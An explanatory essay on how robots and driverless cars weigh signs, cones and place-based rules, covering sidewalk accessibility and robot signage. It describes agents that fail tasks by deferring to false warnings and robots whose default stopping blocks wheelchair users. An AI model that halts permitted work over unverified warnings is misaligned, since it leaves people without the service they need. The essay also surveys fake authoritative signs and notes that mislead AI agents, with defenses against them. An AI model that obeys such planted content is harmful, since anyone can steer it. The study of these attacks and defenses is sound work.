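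An official-looking "No parking" sign is harder to judge, because anyone can buy one. Suppose a homeowner puts one up beside a public street to keep the space free. The sign looks as if the city posted it, but the homeowner has no right to reserve the space. The same sign would be valid in the homeowner's own driveway, so a driverless taxi has to determine where the private land ends, which the sign doesn't show. Parking elsewhere takes the taxi perhaps a minute, so obeying is sensible when the sign's validity is unclear. But if every taxi always obeys, the homeowner gets a private parking space, much like someone in Boston who reserves a shoveled space with a chair. The operator could check the city's parking records once and share the result with the whole fleet.

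The tested models were also worst at judging official appearance. In Samarakoon and colleagues' study, notes purportedly from someone in authority misled GPT-4o and Gemini in more than half of the trials, while plain labels never misled any model. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an AI agent accept a command only from a source it has authenticated, and never infer the source from the content. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent a robot from ever treating a paper sign as an order. The robot could still treat "Road closed" as evidence of a hole in the road, which is usually enough reason to turn around.

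The last case is a traffic cone on a car's hood. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco used cones to disable driverless cars while the state regulator was considering whether to let Waymo and its competitor Cruise operate around the clock. The activists complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2023). KQED, a local broadcaster, describes a car that turned on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. Road crews stand cones on the ground to mark off an area, so a cone on a hood has no authority as a sign. The car still has reasons to stop, because the cone may block a sensor or fall into a cyclist's path, and the person who put it there may be standing close to the wheels. Even a car that recognized the prank would probably have to wait for someone to remove the cone.

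The Denver cones stood on the road, where cones are normally placed, and a photograph of them might look like any small closure. The cars had better evidence if their cameras recorded a man getting out of a Toyota and setting the cones down. A car that has recorded who placed a cone can lower its estimate of the probability that the closure is genuine. It shouldn't lower it to zero, because a driver who has just seen a crash might also put out cones.

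The formula treats p as fixed, but p depends on how machines respond. If cones reliably trap cars, more people will put out false ones, which lowers p for every cone in the city. A company may lose only a few minutes of a car's time by obeying one false cone, but it can lose far more if its cars are known to obey them all.

### Ways to check a sign

A machine can compare a sign with a map or another record. A similar check worked well for Xiao's software agents. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini 3 Flash completed 13 percent when told to put caution first and all of them when told to check warnings against reliable records. GPT-5.4 improved from 33 to 73 percent. But Xiao had labeled which sources to trust, and a street has no such labels. When an attacker could change the records, the agents stopped in at least 93 percent of cases. Stopping was correct given the contents of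 the records, so whoever maintains the records has to protect them.

A record is also much better at confirming a sign than at refuting one. Suppose 99 percent of the closure signs that a car meets are genuine, the city's list includes 90 percent of the genuine closures, and no false sign matches an entry. The probability that an unlisted sign is genuine is

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91

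A car that ignored every closure missing from the list would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

Road authorities could instead authenticate their signs with a digitally signed code that only the authority can produce and any car can check. The code would have to include a place and an expiry time, or someone could move a genuine sign to another street. This would be expensive, since crews would need new equipment for every temporary closure and a way to replace stolen keys. The painter's note and the broom in the doorway would still be unsigned, and machines that ignored everything unsigned would lose most of the guidance that people give one another informally. It seems more sensible to require a signature only where obeying a false sign would do serious harm.

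A separate judging step like Chang and colleagues' needs no new signs, but it takes three calls to a model instead of one. If each call takes half a second, the two extra calls add a second, during which a car traveling at 20 meters per second covers 20 meters. The delay matters little for a sidewalk robot, which can stop and wait for a plan. Chang and colleagues suggest training smaller, faster models for the extra steps.

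Designers can also limit what signs can change. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot must determine what a text is allowed to change as well as what it means. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends keeping trusted rules about authority separate from untrusted content. A delivery robot's software could let signs slow it down, stop it or send it around an obstacle, but never change the recipient of a parcel or raise its top speed. Ordinary code can enforce these limits even if a deceptive sign has corrupted the language model's output. The robot would be less flexible, since it would also disregard a genuine note that the clinic had moved next door. People could still trap it easily, because it would still stop for signs.

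For the rest, the machine can ask a person. A remote supervisor can phone the clinic or the city. But the supervisor may see only what the robot sees, and a fleet that asks about every handwritten note will soon ask more questions than its staff can answer. Asking a bystander is quicker, but the bystander may be the person who put up the sign. In Denver, a supervisor who recognized the man's car from earlier incidents could tell within seconds that the closure was false. The self-driving car would still need someone to move the cones, or permission to drive over them once the man had stepped away.

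## Where rules made for people do not fit machines

A sign can be genuine, current and easy to read and still fit a machine badly, because whoever posted it was thinking of people. Suppose a notice in the clinic's kitchen reads "Wash your hands before handling food". A robot arm that puts sandwiches on trays has no hands, but its gripper gets dirty, so staff who consider the notice's purpose will clean the gripper. The fourth premise of the argument for relying on places is that the requirements a place's information sets for people also apply to machines. That premise holds well enough here once someone uses the rule's purpose to adapt it to the robot.

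Adapting rules made for people only works where a rule exists. Clinics don't post notices forbidding visitors to memorize every face in the waiting room, because no visitor could. A robot with a camera could, but it would find no notice against doing so.

### Limits that took the place of rules

*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), a legal essay about the internet, describes four kinds of constraint on behavior: law, norms, markets (which constrain people through prices), and architecture (the physical world as people find it). Architecture limits snooping because people can't see through walls, and it limits theft because they can't lift very heavy objects.

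*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) describes how new technology can remove protections that depend on physical constraints. Some of these constraints are deliberate, such as a fence around a yard. Others, which Surden calls latent, are by-products of what happens to be difficult at the time. Court files, for example, can contain Social Security numbers and financial details that anyone may look up. When the files were on paper, few people did, because they had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. Putting searchable files online removed most of that effort and the protection it provided, although no lawmaker had decided to remove that protection.

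Lawyers often define a right by what it obliges other people not to do. Surden argues that when difficulty or expense reliably keeps people from doing something, everyone else has the equivalent of a right. But this protection isn't written in any statute, and technology that makes the action easier or less expensive can suddenly remove it. Surden therefore warns against treating the absence of a law as a decision to allow something. The same caution applies to a machine that infers what is allowed from its surroundings. If people have done something in a place for years and nobody has put up a sign against it, it is probably acceptable. But if the action was never practical before, the absence of a sign is hardly any evidence that it is acceptable.

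Surden suggests finding such gaps early by listing the difficulties that a technology reduces and asking what each one was preventing. Surden applies this mainly to privacy, but robots and driverless cars also make it easier to wait, to be in many places at once and to get over obstacles.

### A camera, a line, a parking space and a fence

A delivery robot needs cameras to avoid people. If each robot in a fleet of 200 passes 100 people an hour for ten hours a day, the fleet films 200,000 encounters a day, each at a known time and place. Someone on a bench also sees a crowd go by, but forgets nearly all the faces by evening. This forgetting kept streets fairly anonymous, and anyone who followed strangers around with a notebook would have attracted attention. People can see a robot too, but they can't tell from looking at it whether it keeps the footage.

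A replacement rule could require operators to delete footage within a day and forbid them from searching it for faces. It could make an exception for footage of a collision, because people often forget details of what happened. Surden points out that physical limits prevent harmless or useful acts along with the bad ones, so a rule that replaces them can be narrower.

The main limits on waiting in line are fatigue and the fact that a person can stand in only one line at a time. Suppose a theater gives away 100 tickets at ten in the morning. Someone who would pay $60 for a ticket and values an hour of waiting at $12 will wait at most five hours. If a robot costs its owner $1 an hour, the same person could sensibly send it 60 hours ahead. People who came at dawn might then find 100 robots in front of them, all of which had followed the norm by joining at the back and keeping their place.

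The theater could require people to wait in person. This would restore the old limit, but it would again be unfair to people who can't stand for five hours, so a lottery would probably be better. The limit was never complete, since some people already pay others to stand in line for them, but a human stand-in gets tired and charges more than $1 an hour. The clinic doesn't need such a rule for its courier robots, because they aren't competing for anything scarce and delay the people behind them by only a few seconds.

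Free parking works partly because drivers have other things to do. They park near an errand and leave when it is done, and hardly anyone would spend all day moving a car every two hours to comply with a time limit. An empty robotaxi could do this. If residents and visitors usually fill 170 of a neighborhood's 200 free parking spaces, a fleet that sends 30 cars to wait there takes all the remaining spaces without breaking any posted rule.

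A city could cap the number of waiting cars per fleet or charge fleets for each minute their cars wait. A cap backed only by small fines might fail, because the expected cost of breaking a rule is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the city fines an operator $60 for one violation in twenty, each violation costs $3 on average. An operator that would otherwise pay $5 for a space in a depot saves money by breaking the rule.

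Rules written for individual vehicles can also fail when every vehicle follows them, as Waymo's cars did when a power failure shut off traffic signals in San Francisco. *Make Room for Robots* (Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews, *Issues in Science and Technology*, summer 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages during the power failure and 64 cars that staff had to retrieve manually. California's vehicle code had no provision for so many cars driving cautiously at once.

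A chest-high garden fence keeps out people on foot, but a drone can fly over it. The fence may not even show that the owner wants drones kept out, since it may have been built only to keep a dog in. A rule for drones might set a minimum height over private yards and forbid hovering there, except for a drone delivering to that address. American cities have little power to write such a rule, because the Federal Aviation Administration's authority overrides most local control of flight. They can regulate noise and the sites where drones take off and land, and Princeton, Texas, has used such ordinances to set the operating hours of drone delivery hubs.

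Manufacturers can also build a limit back into the machine. People can break nearly any law, but a car whose software caps its speed at 100 miles per hour, one of Surden's examples, needs no police to enforce that limit. Software could also delete a robot's footage every night. But outsiders can't easily inspect such limits. Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, shares Lorini and Moroni's worry that people don't notice this kind of regulation. Tien adds that people can think about a law, by contrast, and somebody must decide to enforce it. A city that relies on built-in limits should at least publish them and check some of the machines.

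### Who steps aside on a sidewalk

A robot could learn the customs of the sidewalk, but many of them assume that everyone can step aside. When two walkers meet at a narrow spot, one turns sideways or steps onto the grass. A wheelchair user often can't, and neither can a robot programmed to stay on the sidewalk. If a tree narrows the path to 120 centimeters, two walkers who are each 50 centimeters wide can pass each other, but a 70-centimeter wheelchair and a 57-centimeter robot can't, so one has to back up.

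For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities about such encounters. Ten described what they might have to do, such as back up, take another route or go onto grass, where wheels can sink. A wheelchair user who leaves the sidewalk may also have trouble getting back onto it.

Stopping, the usual safe default for a robot, can make matters worse. Three of the interviewees worried that a robot might stop in their path, and steering a manual wheelchair around it takes effort and precision. Han and colleagues also describe a robot that stopped on a curb cut, the small ramp between street and sidewalk, and blocked a wheelchair user crossing the road. The company briefly withdrew the robot. Most walkers could have stepped up the curb beside it. Signs rarely forbid standing on a curb cut, presumably because people on foot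 seldom block one for long. But Living Streets, a British walking charity, points out that robots need the same ramps as wheelchair users, so the two will keep meeting there.

The interviewees were responding to pictures and videos, so their answers show what they fear but not how often it happens. Eighty percent of them were interested in using delivery robots, but 14 of the 15 reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk.

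Living Streets' *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter to the British transport secretary, warns that blind people's white canes and guide dogs do not reliably detect the robots. If a robot blocks the way, a guide dog won't lead its owner into the road to get around it, because it is trained not to. Nine of Han and colleagues' interviewees suggested that robots could announce themselves, but on a crowded sidewalk it may be hard to tell where a voice or beep is coming from.

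In October 2026, Living Streets called for an outright ban on delivery robots (Business Matters, *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread*, 2026). Complaints in the United States are similar. By mid-April 2026, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's sidewalk robots, and over a quarter of them had reported incidents, including collisions and blocked wheelchairs. The signers were not a random sample, so their reports don't show how often robot trips cause problems.

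Operators generally program delivery robots to yield to people, but sometimes people yield first. One Chicago pedestrian who met a robot with its headlights on said, "we instinctively got out of its way." A robot trained to pass people using recordings of such encounters would learn that people make room for it. The recordings wouldn't show that some people moved because they were startled, and they would leave out anyone who had started taking another street to avoid the robots.

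### Pedestrians that weigh 500 pounds

Lawmakers have often put new machines in existing legal categories, as Florida did when it gave delivery robots most of the rights and duties of pedestrians. Pennsylvania also defines them as pedestrians and, according to Han and colleagues, allows them to weigh 500 pounds unloaded and travel at 12 miles per hour. At that weight and speed, a robot has about 3,300 joules of kinetic energy, some 35 times that of an 80-kilogram person walking at a normal pace. Traditional pedestrian rules don't limit weight or speed because the human body already limits both.

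British law does not clearly classify delivery robots. The Highways Act of 1835 forbids driving carriages on footways, and Living Streets has asked the government whether this covers the robots, without getting an answer. In April 2026, the Department for Transport (2026) said it would introduce legislation on small vehicles when parliamentary time allowed. It also said that a bill on English devolution included powers for local leaders to control where such delivery vehicles may go.

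A rule that robots always yield to people doesn't suit every robot. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) gives the example of an automated wheelchair carrying a passenger through an airport. The passenger has as much right to the corridor as anyone on foot, and might miss the flight if the wheelchair gave way to everybody. Once the passenger gets out, the empty wheelchair should yield.

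The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on more detailed rules in a series called ISO 4448. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the drafts include rules for robots to stand aside and to keep a "shy distance" from people, like the margin walkers leave beside a wall. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* criticizes an earlier standard, for personal care robots, because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. Rules like those in the drafts would fill that gap. ISO (2024) has published an overview of the series, but the rules on sidewalk behavior were still drafts in the summer of 2026. They would have no legal force of their own in the United States, though cities could make them a condition of permits.

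A robot can stand aside only where there is room for it. With a shy distance of half a meter, the robot and wheelchair in the earlier example need 0.57 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.77 meters, which many sidewalks don't have. For a similar reason, American accessibility standards require a wider passing space at least every 200 feet on routes less than 60 inches wide. A robot moving at 1.5 meters per second takes about 40 seconds to travel between these spaces, and a wheelchair user may well turn onto the path in that time.

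When a robot meets a wheelchair user on a path too narrow for them to pass, a fair rule would be that the robot always backs out. If two wheelchair users met there, it would make sense for the one nearer to a passing space to reverse. A robot doesn't get tired or hurt its shoulders, so it can reasonably do all the reversing, even if it has nearly reached the other end. Machines sometimes need stricter rules than people because the rules are easier for them to follow.

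For now, the rules depend on the city. Los Angeles sets speed and weight limits for delivery robots and requires their operators to share data. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned the robots from sidewalks and bike lanes. A ban is easy to enforce, but it rules out services that disabled people might want, such as the snow-clearing robots that some of Han and colleagues' interviewees liked.

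### Markings and traffic orders for machines

Authorities can adapt the road instead of adapting the rules to the machines. The part on driving automation in the current American manual on road signs and markings suggests changes such as lane lines at least six inches wide on freeways and chevrons in the wedge beside an exit ramp. Chevrons might have helped the Tesla in Mountain View that followed such a wedge as if it were a lane. They also help human drivers, so this kind of change is easy to justify.

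A digital traffic order gives a machine the rule directly, without a sign or road marking. English councils create most parking bans, local speed limits and temporary closures through legal orders, and use street signs to tell drivers about them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows the government to require authorities to supply this information in digital form. A car could then receive notice of a closure even if its camera missed the sign. An order could also contain rules that only machines need, such as a limit of ten waiting robotaxis per street, without adding a sign for drivers to read.

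Someone has to keep the data and the street consistent, though. If a council puts up a sign for 20 miles per hour and forgets to change the recorded limit from 30, a driverless car that relies on the record will go too fast. Violations are also harder for residents to notice when a rule exists only as data. Anyone can read a parking sign and complain that a car is violating it, but a resident who sees twelve empty robotaxis outside has no reason to suspect that the limit is ten.

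### Signs for robots

Visible signs for machines would avoid that problem. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight kinds of sign, which cover prohibitions, required actions, permissions, hazards, destinations, cooperation with people, maintenance, and services such as charging. A sign's shape and color indicate its kind, and a pictogram shows the action and the object or area concerned. At the clinic, a sign could mark the shelf where robots may leave parcels, so they wouldn't have to infer the right place from the parcels already there. Another could close a room to robots but not to people.

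Qian and colleagues also tested how well seven robot models follow visual cues, including these signs. The models turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot arm movements. In simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting an object in a particular place, the researchers compared an ordinary instruction with one that said only to follow the cue in the picture. They also ran trials with a cue but no instruction. The last two columns of the table cover only signs.

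| Model | Task completed with an ordinary instruction | Told to follow the sign | Sign but no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0% | 74.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 56.0% | 42.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| Action-Sketcher | 96.9% | 64.6% | 47.3% |
| InstructVLA | 95.8% | 53.1% | 38.6% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 98.9% | 65.2% | 42.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.7% | 36.1% | 27.7% |

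Every model did much worse when a sign replaced the ordinary instruction. The scores in the last column may not mean that robots act on signs unasked. OpenVLA-OFT probably got its score by learning which task usually goes with which arrangement of objects, since it never completed a task when told to follow the sign and rarely detected cues of any kind in a separate test. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may account for some of the results.

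The test was also easier than a real room because software drew the signs onto the camera image. When the researchers instead placed signs, text cards and printed codes as objects in the simulated scene, the rate at which models followed them on request fell by an average of 29 percentage points. Objects can be hidden from view, look different from another angle or get knocked over by the arm.

A prohibition is useful only if it can interrupt a task already assigned, and the tested models seem poorly prepared for this. When the instruction and the cue specified different tasks, no model completed the cue's task. A physical robot arm controlled by π0.5 stacked cups as instructed despite a note reading "STOP". Qian and colleagues treat this as the desirable outcome because the robot had no authorization to follow the note. But ignoring the note would have been a failure if a nurse had put it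 there because a cup was cracked. Designers would have to add a step that decides which signs may override a task, like the one Chang and colleagues tested for misleading text.

Only about a tenth of the cues in the benchmark expressed a rule or constraint, so the scores mostly measure whether a robot can learn its task from a sign. Researchers still know little about how well robots would obey a sign barring them from a room. The system also needs testing with people, who might confuse its signs with the ones they already know.

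### Who pays and who gives up space

McFassel and Shell, in *Infrastructure to support robots*, offer a way to calculate whether changing a place is worth the money. They model each kind of robot or person as traveling at some expected cost, change the place in the model, and compare the total savings with the price of the change. In one of their examples, carpets slow down the three robots of a care home. Smooth plastic runners along the edges of the hallways reduce the average simulated trip from 157.86 to 100.68 seconds if the robots replan their routes. The runners cost $1,500 and last a year. With 48 trips a day, and robot time valued at a nursing assistant's wage of $16 an hour, they pay for themselves in

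1,500 / (48 × 57.18 / 3,600 × 16) ≈ 123 days

The result depends heavily on valuing a minute of a robot's time as highly as a minute of a nursing assistant's. If the robot's time is worth $4 an hour, the runners would take 492 days to pay for themselves, and the home would have to replace them before then.

The calculation also leaves out some burdens on the residents. McFassel and Shell keep the runners away from hallway crossings and carpeted doorways because people could trip on the edges. They count it as a benefit that this layout keeps the robots close to the walls, out of everyone's way. But care homes usually have handrails on those walls, and a resident who needs one can't easily let go of it to make room for a robot.

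A care home that installs runners owns the building and benefits from the faster robots, but on a public street the city would normally pay for changes and maintain them while a delivery company got much of the benefit. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring ways for the robots to help fund improvements, through revenue or shared data. Level pavement and wider curb cuts would help wheelchair users as much as robots. Money is simpler than data, because a data-sharing deal gives companies another reason to have their robots record the street, and the city would then also need a rule about what they may keep.

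People have rebuilt streets for machines before. At the start of the twentieth century, American streets had no stop signs, traffic lights or lane lines. Over the following decades, cities divided them into roadways and sidewalks, which made driving more orderly but left pedestrians only the edges. A robot lane on a two-meter-wide sidewalk would take more space from pedestrians, and wheelchair users would have the fewest ways around it. Before approving one, a city could measure whether a wheelchair and a stroller can still pass each other in the remaining space.
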